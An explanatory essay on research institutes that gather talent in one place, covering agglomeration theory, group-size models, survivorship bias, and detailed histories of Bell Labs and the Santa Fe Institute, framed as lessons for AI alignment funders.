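# Research institutes built to concentrate talent on new problems, and their lessons for AI alignment

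## What is a research institute built to concentrate talent, and how is its record judged?

A research institute is an organization whose main work is research, rather than teaching or selling products. Some institutes began when a founder chose talented people, brought them to one place, and gave them money and time to work on one group of problems, hoping for results that universities and companies would not produce. Bell Labs, the laboratory of the American telephone company AT&T, is the best-known example. Later ones include the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico, which studies complex systems; the Perimeter Institute in Canada, which works on theoretical physics; and the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia, where the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large private funder of biology, employs neuroscientists and microscope builders side by side.

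Governments have recently taken up the idea. In May 2026 the US National Science Foundation announced plans to invest up to $1.5 billion over ten years in independent research teams called X-Labs, according to MeriTalk's *NSF Plans $1.5B Funding for ‘Breakthrough’ X-Labs Science Partnerships*. The teams are intended for work that is "hard to pursue through traditional grants and laboratories". Caleb Watney of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had proposed a larger program of 25 such labs, each receiving $10 million to $50 million a year for seven years, AIP reported. That comes to at least $1.75 billion. In Britain, the Tony Blair Institute has called for a new kind of laboratory built for risk and long-term research visions. The non-profit Convergent Research sets up focused research organizations (FROs), which are time-limited non-profit teams run like start-ups. Each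 FRO builds one tool, dataset or system for a whole field.

Funders of AI alignment, the research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, have taken similar risks on small independent institutes. AI companies have built safety teams to research how to make their own systems safe. Whether these institutes and teams can learn anything from Bell Labs or Janelia depends on what those places had in common and how well anyone can measure what they achieved.

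### What sets such an institute apart

The founder of a talent-concentrating institute chooses the problems and the people, and brings those people together long enough to affect each other's work. The institute usually also pays for much of the research through core funding, which is money it gives its own researchers in place of competitive outside grants.

A university department does little of this. It hires people to cover and teach a discipline, and each of them then seeks grants for their own project. Funding rules also treat departments and new institutes differently. Times Higher Education's *UKRI urged to loosen funding rules for new research bodies* (2026) describes an open letter to UK Research and Innovation, the main British public funder. UKRI requires newer organizations to show three years of audited accounts and research income or spending that averages £500,000 a year.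 The signatories, some of whom would gain from a change, call this a "de facto ban on supporting new organisations", because a new institute can get public money only through a university partner, if at all. NSF, by contrast, requires X-Labs to become independent. According to Heterodox STEM's *The Institute for Progress and Science Funding*, a university may lead an X-Lab's preparatory phase but must then spin the lab out as a separate organization with its own governance.

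A grant programme also selects talented people, but it leaves them where they are. HHMI runs both kinds of scheme. It funds about 300 "investigators", most of whom lead groups at universities and other research institutions, and in 2001 it decided to build Janelia, which brings excellent biologists together in the same building. Rubin and O'Shea recall in *Looking back and looking forward at Janelia* that the alternative under discussion was to add 60 more investigators.

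A company laboratory counts as one of these institutes only if its researchers may pursue problems with no product deadline. Bell Labs meets this condition, and whether AI safety teams do is an open question. A company's development group does not, because its members, though they share a building, work on products the company means to sell, on the company's schedule.

A regional cluster, such as the computer firms of Silicon Valley or the drug companies around Boston, also gathers many people who work on related problems in one place. Economists call this gathering, and the gains that come from it, agglomeration. Nobody picked the cluster's members or assigned them a problem. An institute tries to get the same gains deliberately, on a much smaller scale.

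### How concentration could help: sharing, matching and learning

The standard account of those gains comes from urban economics. In *Micro-foundations of Urban Agglomeration Economies*, Duranton and Puga (2003) group the explanations of why people crowd into cities into three mechanisms they call sharing, matching and learning. They trace the ideas to the economist Alfred Marshall, writing in 1890. The theory is about cities, so applying it to institutes is an analogy, though a close one.

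People share some facilities because they can't be built at a small scale. Duranton and Puga give the example of an ice rink. A thousand people can share one, but nobody can build each of them a usable rink a thousandth of the size. The same is true of electron microscopes and good machine shops. The cost per user falls as more people share a facility, until too many want to use it at once or some live too far away.

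Specialists can be shared too. In a second model of Duranton and Puga's, final producers buy from specialist suppliers, each of whom must cover a fixed cost before selling anything. A larger workforce can support more kinds of specialist, and the producers do better work with more kinds to draw on. Total output then grows as $L^{1+\varepsilon}$, where $L$ is the amount of labour and $\varepsilon$ is a positive number. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, twice the labour gives about 2.14 times the output. In a laboratory, the specialists would be the glassblower, the protein chemist and the software engineer, and one small group could not keep any of them busy.

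The need to share resources can justify building a shared facility, but it does not by itself justify moving researchers into an institute, because outsiders could book the facility by the week.

Matching is the pairing of people with the problems, colleagues and tools that suit them. A larger pool makes a suitable match more likely to exist and raises the expected quality of the best one. A city matches people through its job market, while an institute does much of its matching when it hires. For example, a director can look for a chemist whose dyes a microscope builder needs.

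Learning covers how people produce new knowledge, pass it on and accumulate it. Here the gain is often a spillover, a benefit that one researcher's work or presence gives to others without a contract or payment: the remark over lunch that saves a colleague three months. Founders of institutes talk about this mechanism more than the other two, and economists understand it least. Puga (2009), in *The magnitude and causes of agglomeration economies*, judged that his field had good models of sharing and matching but not a deep enough understanding of learning. (Later researchers have measured the effects of proximity more directly, in comparisons that deserve separate treatment.)

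### Ten people make 45 pairs

Part of the appeal of concentration is that it increases the number of pairs of researchers who can talk in person. A group of $N$ people contains $N(N-1)/2$ pairs, so ten researchers on one site form 45 pairs. If the same ten are split evenly between two sites, there are only 20 same-site pairs, less than half as many.

Kenna and Berche (2010), in *Critical mass and the dependency of research quality on group size*, built a model of research groups on this count. The strength of a group is

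$$S = aN + b\,\frac{N(N-1)}{2},$$

where $a$ is what an average member contributes alone and $b$ is what an average working pair adds. Suppose, purely for illustration, that $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0.1. The single site then has a strength of 14.5 and the two half-sites together have 12, with exactly the same people.

The benefit of adding people is limited because each pair takes time to maintain. Suppose each pair needs an hour a week to stay useful to each other. A member of the five-person site then spends four hours a week on this, and a member of the ten-person site spends nine. At forty people it takes 39 hours, which leaves almost no time for research in a normal working week. In practice, people stop trying to work with everyone well before that and settle into subgroups. Kenna and Berche therefore add a breakpoint, the size beyond which one person can no longer work with everybody and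 further growth raises quality per person only slowly.

They tested the model on the 2008 Research Assessment Exercise, in which panels of experts graded the work of British university groups. Among 45 groups in applied mathematics, average quality rose with size up to about 12.5 people and then flattened. This breakpoint varies widely by field. Berche, Holovatch and colleagues (2015), in *Academic research groups*, put it at about 25 for physics, about 41 for the medical sciences and four or fewer for pure mathematics. They found three candidate breakpoints for computer science, at 11, 33 and 49, perhaps because the label covers several different kinds of work.

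Kenna and Berche use the breakpoint to calculate critical mass, which ordinarily means the smallest number of people or amount of money a research effort needs to succeed or sustain itself. Above the breakpoint, each newcomer adds a roughly constant amount to the group's strength. Below it, each newcomer adds more the larger the group already is, because there are more colleagues to pair up with. Once a group passes half the breakpoint, a newcomer adds more to it than a newcomer adds to a group above the breakpoint, so critical mass in applied mathematics is about six people. Kenna and Berche consider smaller groups vulnerable over the long run, but Berche and colleagues stress that no group is too small to do high-quality research.

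The model is open to doubt because quality may cause size, as good groups attract people and grow. Kenna and Berche accept that this happens but deny that it dominates. Berche and colleagues argue that if it did, quality and size would rise together without limit, whereas the real curves bend. This argument is not decisive, because a group whose whole output earns the top grade cannot score any higher, so some flattening would appear whatever the cause. A safer lesson is that the number of scientists who work on the same problem and still have time to talk matters more than total headcount, since an institute with 300 scientists is far past any of these breakpoints.

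### The choices a founder has to make

Seven choices account for most of the differences between institutes.

Who pays, and for how long, comes first because it constrains the other choices in setting up an institute. A single patron who provides core funding frees researchers from writing grant applications, but can also close the institute with one decision. Payment by milestone, which NSF has chosen for X-Labs, protects the funder but suits only work whose steps can be named in advance.

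Founders must also decide between residents and visitors. A resident institute employs most of its researchers full time, while a visitor institute keeps a small permanent staff and relies on people whose main job is elsewhere. The visitor model costs less and brings in a wider variety of people, but the pairs of researchers it brings together may collaborate for only a few weeks.

Small groups keep senior scientists at the bench and push them to collaborate, but they need shared engineering support because a group of three cannot build its own instruments. Janelia starts a new group leader with two lab members and access to shared expert staff, which Rubin and O'Shea reckon is equal to a university group of five. That is their own estimate, but it shows why copying the small groups without the engineers would leave out a necessary part of the design.

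When an institute works on a narrow problem, colleagues understand each other and most pairs of them could usefully work together, but if the founder chose badly, everyone is working on the wrong problem. A fixed term, meaning an end date set in advance for a research area, an appointment or a whole organization, limits the damage from such a mistake and makes room for new people. Tenure protects slow work and dissent, but Rubin and O'Shea report that many scientists gave it up to join Janelia, so its absence need not put off good recruits, at least where the funding is generous.

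The last choice is whether the results have a user, somebody outside the research group who needs them and will notice if they do not work. An FRO's users are other laboratories, and NSF hopes that an X-Lab's will be private investors. An institute for pure theory may have no users except other theorists, in which case it needs another way to discover its mistakes.

### How to judge a record

The obvious measure is discoveries, which prizes and citations roughly count. Discoveries come late and unevenly, and one great result can make thirty ordinary years look brilliant. Tools are easier to track, because one can count the laboratories that asked for a copy. New fields matter more than discoveries or tools, but they are hard to date and usually have several claimants. An institute may also do much of its good by training people who go on to do their best work elsewhere. All these results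 should be compared with what else the money would have bought (for Janelia, those 60 investigators).

None of these measures shows whether the work depended on the institute. To judge that, Rubin and O'Shea ask whether the work would have been done elsewhere in the same period if the institute had not existed, which they call the "deletion test." They are confident that Janelia passes, though both were at HHMI, which funds Janelia, when they wrote this.

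The words "in the same period" matter. If a rival group was two years behind, the institute deserves credit for getting the result two years sooner, which may be worth a great deal or very little. Without the institute, its staff would also have worked somewhere else, probably somewhere good, and what they would have done there has to be subtracted from the institute's total. Since nobody can observe the world without the institute, the evidence is always indirect, such as whether competitors published the same result soon afterwards, whether ordinary funders had turned the project down, and whether it needed equipment or a mix of skills that no university had.

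### Survivors, and people who arrive with the idea

Even a careful judgement of one institute can mislead if the institute was picked because it was famous. Survivorship bias is the error of drawing lessons from famous successes while overlooking failures that shared their features. Suppose 50 institutes make bold bets and 50 play safe. Ten of the bold ones produce work worth 100 points each, and the other 40 produce nothing and close. Every safe institute produces 20 points. Both groups average 20 points, so boldness made no difference to expected results. But an observer who looks only at the surviving institutes will find that the bold ones score five times as high, and will recommend boldness.

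The organization theorist Jerker Denrell has made this argument about companies. In an account from Stanford Graduate School of Business (2004), he adds that people call a decision visionary if it worked and reckless if it failed, even when the decisions were much the same and the outcomes differed by chance. Where luck plays a large part, the best performers may be the worst ones to imitate. One Useful Thing's *When Survivorship Bias meets Superstitious Learning* suggests looking instead at firms that did well but not spectacularly, since their success probably owes more to skill. Science policy tends to imitate the most famous successes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Rebuild Corporate Research for a Stronger American Future*, for instance, proposes a "Bell Labs X" modeled on the most celebrated laboratory of the twentieth century. The plan may be a good one, but the fame of Bell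 Labs is poor evidence for it. One would also want to know about laboratories that had similar freedom and money but failed.

Selection also makes a single institute's record hard to judge. These institutes hire people who already look likely to do something important, and some arrive with the important idea. A physicist might join in January with a half-written theory and publish it in December. The institute's name is on the paper, but the idea came from somewhere else. The institute may still have contributed a great deal if the physicist had no job or laboratory before, or almost nothing if three universities had made offers. Dated notebooks, earlier talks and rejected grant applications can sometimes help distinguish these cases.

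Working habits raise the same difficulty. Rubin and O'Shea found that they generally could not change how a scientist preferred to work after hiring, so Janelia learned to recruit only people who already wanted to collaborate in small groups. As a result, a comparison between Janelia's scientists and other biologists reflects Janelia's hiring at least as much as its building, budget or lunches. The cleanest way to separate these effects is a natural experiment, in which an event changes researchers' conditions for reasons unrelated to their work. But such events usually alter one feature of a workplace, such as who sits near whom, and almost never a whole institute.

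## What made Bell Labs productive, and could it be repeated?

AT&T, which ran most US telephone service, set up Bell Telephone Laboratories in 1925. Over the next sixty years, the laboratory's staff invented the transistor, helped invent the laser, founded information theory and wrote the Unix operating system. *What the Legendary Bell Labs Can Teach Us About Innovation* (Gertner, 2026) counts 11 Nobel Prizes and about 30,000 patents. *Memories* (Noll, 2015), by a former Bell Labs engineer, lists 12 Nobel Prizes and adds that some of the winners started the work before they came or continued it after they left.

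Journal papers are a broader measure of research output than prizes. In 1956 and 1957 the *Physical Review*, the leading American physics journal, published 66 papers from Bell Labs. Only Berkeley, MIT, Chicago and two national laboratories had more, according to Invention & Technology's *What Made Bell Labs Great*. Most people agree that this is an extraordinary record for a telephone company, but they disagree about whether another founder could recreate the conditions that produced it.

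### Telephone calls paid for the research

AT&T owned the local telephone companies, the long-distance lines and Western Electric, which made the equipment. AT&T and Western Electric jointly owned Bell Labs. The government allowed and regulated the monopoly, which made its income unusually steady. *Resuscitating industrial research without monopoly money* (Riordan, 2010), a historian's letter to Physics Today, estimates that a few pennies of every dollar spent on long-distance calls supported research and development at Bell Labs and Western Electric. Managers could therefore support work that might take decades to pay off, since AT&T expected to be running the same network by then.

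The laboratory was very large, but its research arm was small. Noll puts the staff at more than 14,000 in 1965 and more than 24,000 in 1981. According to Gertner, the annual budget had reached $2 billion by the early 1980s, or about $7 billion in today's money. About 6 percent of the staff worked in the formal research area, or roughly 840 people in 1965. Research of all kinds took about 12 percent of the laboratory's budget and 0.3 percent of AT&T's revenue. Most of the other staff developed switches, cables and transmission systems. The 840 people in research, whom people usually have in mind when they want to recreate Bell Labs, worked inside a development organization about fifteen times as large.

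Mervin Kelly gave this organization its shape. He was a physicist who became director of research in 1936 and president in 1951, and he had firm ideas about how a discovery turns into a working telephone system. His colleague Pierce (1975), in *Mervin Joe Kelly*, sets them out at length. Kelly divided the work before manufacture into three areas:

- Research and fundamental development had no schedule. Researchers looked for new knowledge, and a neighbouring group learned enough about each new device for engineers to design with it.
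- Systems engineering took about 10 percent of the scientific and technical staff. These people knew both the research and the telephone network, and they decided which new systems were worth building, at what cost and to what plan.
- Specific development and design ran to a strict program. Engineers built a laboratory model, then a preproduction model that they tested in the field, then a final design for Western Electric to manufacture.

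Kelly also put branch laboratories inside Western Electric's factories, so that the engineers who finished a design worked beside the people who made it. But he kept research under its own management. He thought scientists who followed their inventions into development would lose touch with their field, and that many would eventually stop doing productive research. He also blamed delays in some large military projects on teams that mixed exploration with scheduled design.

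Bell Labs was not guaranteed funding, even with a monopoly behind it. Kelly twice handed his resignation to the president of AT&T because he thought important work was underfunded, and both times he got the money.

### The transistor, step by step

In the 1930s the telephone network depended on vacuum tubes and relays, both of which wore out. The tubes amplified voices on long lines, but they were fragile and used a lot of power. Relays, which are switches moved by electromagnets, connected the calls, and their moving parts were costly to maintain. Kelly knew the tubes well, since his group had raised the life of an amplifier tube from 1,000 hours to 80,000. He hoped to replace relays with switches made from semiconductors, materials such as silicon whose ability to conduct electricity can change greatly with heat, light or impurities. The problem came from the network's needs, and nobody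 solved it for about a decade.

Next Kelly hired people who might solve it. Few companies wanted physicists during the Depression, and he used AT&T's money to recruit several of the best young ones, including William Shockley from MIT. Some of the recruits taught themselves the new physics of solids in a study group, one textbook chapter a week. In 1938 Kelly gave Shockley and a few others unusual freedom to choose their own problems in semiconductors. Here the organization contributed money when rivals had little, and a manager willing to spend it on people years before they produced anything.

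The materials for transistors came largely from wartime radar research. Russell Ohl, a Bell Labs chemist, tested more than a hundred crystalline substances as detectors of radar's short radio waves and chose silicon. When he needed purer samples, two metallurgists at the laboratory made them. The staff then learned that tiny amounts of chosen impurities gave silicon predictable electrical properties. A small institute might have employed someone like Ohl, but probably not the metallurgists as well. Some of the progress happened at Purdue University, though, where a group prepared pure germanium, the material used in the first transistors.

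In July 1945 Kelly reorganized physical research around solids and set up small mixed teams. Shockley's team included a second theorist, John Bardeen, and two experimental physicists, Walter Brattain and Gerald Pearson, who had studied semiconductors for more than ten years. It also had a physical chemist, a circuit expert and two technical assistants. A university of the time would have struggled to put these people in one group, because they would have belonged to different departments.

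In his first design, Shockley mounted a sliver of semiconductor close to a metal plate. A weak voltage on the plate should have drawn extra charge into the sliver and changed how well it conducted, so that a small signal on the plate controlled a much larger current through the sliver. The device did not work, and Shockley asked Bardeen to find out why. Bardeen proposed that electrons trapped on the semiconductor's surface were shielding its interior from the plate's electric field.

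After surface effects ruined Shockley's design, managers at Bell Labs encouraged Bardeen and Brattain to study the semiconductor's surface, which they did for more than a year. A company in a hurry might have dropped the project or ordered another design. Of all the steps toward the transistor, this one owed the most to the laboratory's patience. In November 1947 the two made what Riordan describes as a serendipitous discovery, and by December they had a working amplifier, the point-contact transistor. In it, two fine wires set very close together touched the surface of a piece of germanium. The device depended on the same surface effects that had ruined Shockley's design.

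Kelly then followed his own rule by giving the development of the new device to another manager and leaving Shockley free to keep doing research. By 1949 Shockley had designed the junction transistor, which worked inside the crystal rather than at its delicate surface. Three layers of the crystal contain different impurities, and a small current into the thin middle layer controls a larger current across all three. Making this transistor required a nearly perfect crystal. Gordon Teal, a chemist at Bell Labs, learned to pull large single crystals from molten germanium and to add the impurities as each crystal grew.

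The silicon transistor took longer. In Gertner's account, Morris Tanenbaum returned to the laboratory one evening in March 1955 and melted aluminum wires into a layered piece of silicon that his metallurgist colleagues had prepared. He wrote in his notebook that the transistor "should be a cinch to make". He could judge this partly because his employer's own factories would make it.

Without Bell Labs, someone else would probably have invented the first transistor soon anyway. *Potential factors in Bell Labs' intellectual progress, Pt. 1*, a set of reading notes on Gertner's history, points out that Julius Lilienfeld had independently patented the field-effect idea and that Herbert Mataré independently made a point-contact transistor in 1948, which puts Bell Labs about a year ahead. Its lead may have been longer on the junction transistor and on manufacturing methods, where its metallurgists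 and factories mattered more.

### Two results nobody had ordered

Nobody at AT&T had asked for information theory, though Kelly had asked for a replacement for tubes and relays. The mathematician Claude Shannon published the theory in 1948, showing how to measure information in bits and proving that every channel, however noisy, has a maximum rate at which it can carry messages with as few errors as the engineer likes. John Mayo, a later president of Bell Labs, told Gertner that he could only guess why Kelly's generation invested so heavily in "the unknown". Nothing forced them to fund a mathematician like Shannon, and telephone companies in other countries did not do that sort of work.

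Gilliam, however, points out in *How did places like Bell Labs know how to ask the right questions?* that Shannon had spent the years before this work on wartime systems for aiming guns, cryptography and the mathematics of carrying calls more efficiently, and that colleagues often pulled him into their practical problems. The unicycle rides and chess machines mostly came later, when fame had earned him a freedom that he called "something of a special favor". Gilliam judges that Shannon produced little in this period compared with his earlier work. This is weak evidence about how much freedom helps, because it is one man's career and mathematicians often do their best work early whatever their employer does.

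Unix had an even looser connection to the telephone business. Ken Thompson and Dennis Ritchie developed it at Bell Labs as an operating system, the basic software that runs a computer's other programs. A 1956 legal settlement barred AT&T from selling computer products, so Bell Labs gave Unix to universities free, which made it popular there. Its wide influence therefore came partly from a legal restriction that no founder of a laboratory would choose.

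### How free were the researchers?

Gilliam describes the arrangement at Bell Labs as a "long leash, but a narrow fence": basic researchers could explore for a while and had no boss in the usual sense, but their work had to bear on the telephone system. He disagrees with admirers, who often cite Bell Labs as proof that a company should hire clever people and leave them alone.

John Pierce, who later wrote the memoir of Kelly, arrived in 1936 with instructions to do research on vacuum tubes and almost no other guidance. He found this so confusing that he later compared it to "cruel and unusual punishment". He learned from colleagues that they needed better tubes for amplifiers, so he worked on those, and then on tubes for radar. He guessed that ten researchers needed more guidance for every one who needed more freedom.

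Two other arrangements regularly brought problems to the researchers' attention. Nobody could refuse a colleague's request for help, so specialists constantly heard about what was going wrong in the factories and on the lines. The systems engineers looked for problems full time. One former executive liked to say that a new plastic covering for telephone cables had saved more money than the entire research budget for the decade in which Bell chemists developed it. A problem like that could be treated as a maintenance expense for years without a researcher hearing of it.

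Cellular telephony shows the systems engineers at their best. In 1947 two Bell engineers, Doug Ring and Rae Young, proposed covering a region with small hexagonal cells. Neighbouring cells would use different frequencies, and cells farther apart could reuse them. In 1966 Dick Frenkiel and Phil Porter took up the plan. They had to decide how large a cell should be, how to split it as the number of callers grew, and how to pass a moving caller from one antenna to the next without interrupting the call. They studied maps, counted hills and worked out the costs before hundreds of development engineers started on the hardware. Gilliam argues that their planning kept the larger team from spending years on the wrong problems.

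Other evidence suggests that Bell Labs limited what its researchers could pursue. Karl Jansky discovered radio waves from space in the early 1930s while looking for the source of static on transatlantic calls, and management barred him from pursuing the subject. Noll remembers managers ending a study of intelligence in pigeons and a large project on waveguides (hollow tubes for carrying signals), which optical fibre eventually replaced. Department heads ranked every member of the professional staff once a year. The laboratory also hired people whose dissertations matched its interests, so it rarely had to steer them much.

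But not everyone at Bell Labs felt restricted in what they could study. The physicist Douglas Osheroff, who won a Nobel Prize for work on superfluid helium, said in an interview that his part of the laboratory could research whatever it wanted (quoted in Corneliussen, 2013, *Is legendary Bell Labs the US's "gold standard for innovation"?*). Gilliam is probably right about the typical researcher, but his account does not cover Osheroff's group. Bell Labs selected people carefully and surrounded them with telephone problems, and it also had enough money to employ a few physicists whose work had no obvious use.

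### The corridors at Murray Hill

The most popular design lesson from Bell Labs comes from its building at Murray Hill, New Jersey, where most of the staff moved from Manhattan in 1941. Gertner writes that Kelly personally designed it with departments spread apart, so that scientists would have to walk, meet and talk. Newspaper columnists have since praised its deliberately long corridors, usually in arguments about office design or remote work.

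Noll, who worked there in the 1960s, calls this a myth. He agrees that people talked in the hallways and kept their doors open, but denies that anyone designed the corridors to bring people together. He joined about twenty years after the building opened, so he did not witness the planning. But a Bell Labs executive quoted in Gertner's book said that the laboratory had connected the buildings to avoid fixed boundaries between departments and encourage "free interchange". This is evidence that Bell Labs meant to mix people, though it does not show that anyone chose the length of a corridor to make them meet.

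Nobody has shown that the corridors improved the research, even if Gertner is right about what they were meant to do. Kelly appointed the transistor team, and Ohl got his metallurgists by asking for them.

### The 1956 settlement opened the patents

In 1949 the US government sued to end AT&T's hold on the market for telephone equipment. Under the 1956 consent decree that settled the case, AT&T kept Western Electric but could not expand beyond telecommunications. It also had to license all its existing patents without royalties, including those unrelated to telephones.

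The decree allows an unusually good test of what Bell's inventions were worth to other companies. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) matches Bell's patents exactly with comparable patents that had other owners and were unaffected by the decree. It compares how many later inventions built on each group. If the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, any gap that opened after 1956 measures the effect of free licences.

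The 2017 working paper *How antitrust enforcement can spur innovation* estimates that free licences to Bell's patents increased the number of later inventions building on them by about 17 percent. The increase lasted and came mainly from young and small companies, but it occurred only outside telecommunications. According to VoxEU's summary of the same name, Bell's direct rivals gained nothing because AT&T's local companies refused to connect any telephone that Western Electric had not made. Even with free access to the patents, a rival had almost no customers.

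The study measures the effect of sharing inventions that Bell Labs had already made, so it cannot show which features of the laboratory produced them. It probably also understates the total benefit of Bell's openness to other companies, because AT&T had started sharing earlier. According to History of Computer Communications, AT&T held seminars on transistor technology in the early 1950s and in 1952 licensed it to anyone for a royalty of at least 5 percent of sales. The antitrust suit may have encouraged AT&T to share the technology.

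The monopoly thus paid for the research while limiting its use in telephony. Butler (2010), in *Resuscitating industrial research without monopoly money*, replies to Riordan that AT&T often delayed its own innovations because, without competitors, it could spread out their introduction to protect its returns. Mobile telephony took about thirty years to go from the 1947 proposal to a trial in Chicago. Gertner treats this as an example of patience. Difficult engineering and slow regulators explain much of the delay, but a competitor might have pushed AT&T to move faster.

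### What happened after 1984

A second antitrust case broke up the Bell System on January 1, 1984. AT&T kept Western Electric and the long-distance business but gave up its local telephone companies, which became seven independent regional firms. About 3,000 of Bell Labs' 22,000 employees moved to a new organization, Bellcore, that served those firms. The rest stayed with AT&T, which now had to compete.

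A few years after the break-up, the National Science Foundation asked Noll to study its effects. He added up the figures for the separate parts of the old laboratory and found that funding and staff numbers had held up well, though he was worried about the future. These early figures do not support the common account, also given in Hackaday's *What Would It Take To Recreate Bell Labs?* (2024), that the money dried up after the break-up.

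The first change was that research had to help profits sooner. Riordan writes that managers found it increasingly difficult to justify research that might not do so within several years. In 1990 Arno Penzias, a Nobel laureate who ran research, reorganized the laboratory around more immediate business needs. Leading scientists left for universities, and the University of Illinois received a flood of applications from Bell Labs. The physicist Robert Dynes, one of those who left, said that good research had once been enough, but the important measure was now its relevance to AT&T's business.

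AT&T split again in 1996, when it spun off its equipment business and Bell Labs as Lucent. Lucent merged with the French company Alcatel in 2006, and Nokia has owned the laboratory since 2016. The head of its core research told Marketplace, in *Bell Labs, the research center behind the transistor and so much more* (2022), that researchers can still pursue an intuition.

The decline of Bell Labs after the break-up suggests that secure funding mattered a great deal, since many of the same people stayed in the same buildings while their source of money changed. But other things were changing too. Start-ups in Silicon Valley could offer ambitious engineers a share of the company, which Bell Labs could not. General Motors and General Electric, which no court had broken up, also had research laboratories in the 1970s, and Osheroff recalled that companies like these came to doubt that their laboratories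 gave them any competitive advantage. Noll thought the best years were over well before 1984. When he returned from a post in Washington in 1973, he found that the new leaders of research lacked the vision of their predecessors.

### Could anyone build another one?

Brian Potter, who writes the newsletter Construction Physics, argued in 2024 that Bell Labs cannot be recreated because the conditions it thrived in no longer exist. According to the summary in The Browser's *Recreating Feet*, the laboratory drew on discoveries from the Second World War and on a monopoly that controlled every stage from research to telephone service. The history of the transistor supports his argument well. Radar work supplied the materials, the Depression made physicists easy to hire, and telephone customers, who had no other provider, funded the research.

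The monopoly cannot fully explain Bell Labs' success, because AT&T had much the same advantage in 1930, when Bell Labs was one of several strong industrial laboratories. Du Pont's chemists would soon invent nylon, and Irving Langmuir of General Electric was about to win a Nobel Prize. By the 1950s Bell Labs had no equal among them, but by then Kelly had changed whom it hired and how it organized research, and the war had changed solid-state physics. Because these changes overlapped, nobody can say exactly how much of the rise was due to Kelly.

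Gertner accepts that Bell Labs was lucky in much of its situation, but credits Kelly with exploiting it. Gertner's main lesson for new organizations is the link between research and use. Researchers at Bell Labs knew that Western Electric could manufacture a good idea and that AT&T would use it in its network. Pierce agreed. He told Noll that a laboratory needs a clear purpose and stable money, and he worried that AT&T after 1984 could provide neither, because selling equipment brings in less steady income than providing an essential service.

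Bell Labs still made bad judgements despite that link. It spent more than $500 million on the Picturephone, a telephone with a screen, which went into service in Chicago in 1971, but customers did not want it. According to Noll, the only consumer research had been a demonstration at the 1964 World's Fair. The engineers had close contact with the network and its operators, but customers of a monopoly could not warn them by switching to a competitor. Bell Labs managers also saw little value in the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet.

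Pierce also warned that Kelly's separation of research from development could fail under weak leaders. Researchers could drift away from the company's purpose, the rest of the company could ignore them, and systems engineers could lose touch with both. A new institute that copied the three areas without a leader like Kelly to hold them together might get these problems before any of the benefits.

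Founders still try to repeat Bell Labs. Janelia's planners took it as one of their models. In *Let's re-create Bell Labs* (Physics Today, 2018), the physicist Mark Raizen proposed a foundation whose fellows, mostly tenured professors, would do independent research for six years while permanent engineers turned inventions into products. The long terms and the permanent engineers resemble Bell Labs. It is much harder to copy the telephone network, which gave Bell Labs new problems every day, although an AI company's safety team has a similar source of problems in the company's own models.

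Gilliam recommends the Bell Labs practice that is easiest to copy, hiring systems engineers. He suggests at least one for every ten basic researchers, whereas Bell Labs had about as many systems engineers as basic researchers. He argues that researchers can usually find a good problem by themselves, but that finding the best one in a complicated system is a separate full-time job. He also notes that General Electric and Du Pont had similar positions under other names, so Bell Labs is not the only example. However, the one-in-ten figure is his own guess, and all three companies already had large businesses where a systems engineer could find problems.

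## What did the Santa Fe Institute achieve with few residents and many visitors?

The Santa Fe Institute is nearly the opposite of Bell Labs. It has no products or laboratory benches, and as a visitor institute it employs only a few researchers full time. It studies complex systems, such as economies, immune systems and cities, whose overall behavior is hard to predict from their many interacting parts.

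Admirers credit the institute with making complexity a recognized field, producing useful models, and finding general laws of complex systems. The evidence is strongest for the first of these and weakest for the last.

### The founders wanted a university

George Cowan, a chemist who had worked on the wartime atomic bomb, was a senior scientist at Los Alamos National Laboratory. In 1982 he started weekly discussions there about a new institute for problems that fell between disciplines. The physicist David Pines, who soon joined, thought universities were badly equipped to help new fields grow. Another early organizer recalled that a physicist and a biologist who wanted to work together had to ask for money as one or the other (German, *Conception to birth*, a history written for the institute).

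The founders chose Santa Fe, which has no large research university. Murray Gell-Mann, a Nobel laureate in physics and the institute's first chairman, described it as "a place removed from the pressure of received ideas", a phrase that the institute's *A Message from SFI Vice President for Science* still repeats. Convenience probably mattered as well, since most of the founders worked at Los Alamos, a short drive away.

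In the autumn of 1984, about 60 invited scientists attended two workshops on the plan. Stephen Wolfram, then a 25-year-old physicist, went to the first, which he dates to October 5–6 (German puts it later in the month). In *My Part in an Origin Story*, he writes that a couple of dozen men, mostly in their sixties, spent the afternoon discussing how to organize a great interdisciplinary university, until he asked what they would do if they raised only a few million dollars instead of two billion. Cowan asked for his suggestion, and Wolfram proposed concentrating on "complex systems theory". He had been experimenting with cellular automata, grids of cells that change state according to simple rules about their neighbours, and had found that some produced very complicated patterns.

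Wolfram was writing 35 years later and admits he does not remember his exact words. His book version has "hundreds of millions" instead of two billion. He probably did help settle the subject, but the invitation he received had already mentioned "highly complex, interactive systems", and German's history does not mention him.

*The Santa Fe Institute's Economic and Geographical Influence on the Computational Bent* (Li Vigni, 2025) describes a founding document from the archives, dated 1984, that set a target of $230 million, including $80 million for forty professorial chairs, $60 million to hire a hundred scientists and $20 million for laboratories, offices and classrooms. The institute's budget in 1985 was $83,000. Two federal agencies then each agreed to give $250,000 a year, and the bank Citicorp promised $1 million over four years for research on economics. This was enough for workshops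 and a few salaries. Pines told German that the founders formally gave up the idea of a graduate university only after 1991.

The founders relied on visitors because they could not pay for the large resident faculty they wanted, not because they thought visitors did better science. They also wanted some experimental work, but the house they eventually bought stood in a residential area, and the neighbours objected. To get permission to move in, the institute promised the city in 1993 that it would never build laboratories there.

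### How the visitor design works

In 1995 the institute supported six full-time researchers in Santa Fe and 50 external faculty who worked elsewhere (Horgan, 1995, *From Complexity to Perplexity*). External professors usually keep the title for years but spend only a few weeks a year in Santa Fe.

Visitors who came whenever it suited them would seldom meet. If two professors each picked a three-week stay at random in the same year, the chance that their visits would overlap is about 12 percent. Workshops solve this problem by bringing people with a common interest to Santa Fe at the same time. In 1987, for example, ten economists and ten other scientists spent two weeks discussing the economy as an evolving system, and Citicorp paid for a continuing program afterwards.

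Visits also help the institute choose residents. The biologist C. Brandon Ogbunu became a part-time resident professor in 2025 after three years on the external faculty, so he and the institute had time to see whether the arrangement suited them.

The institute grants no degrees, so it trains people through short courses. Its summer school opened in 1988, and more than a thousand students had attended by 2010. Many were doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers who took the methods back to their own universities.

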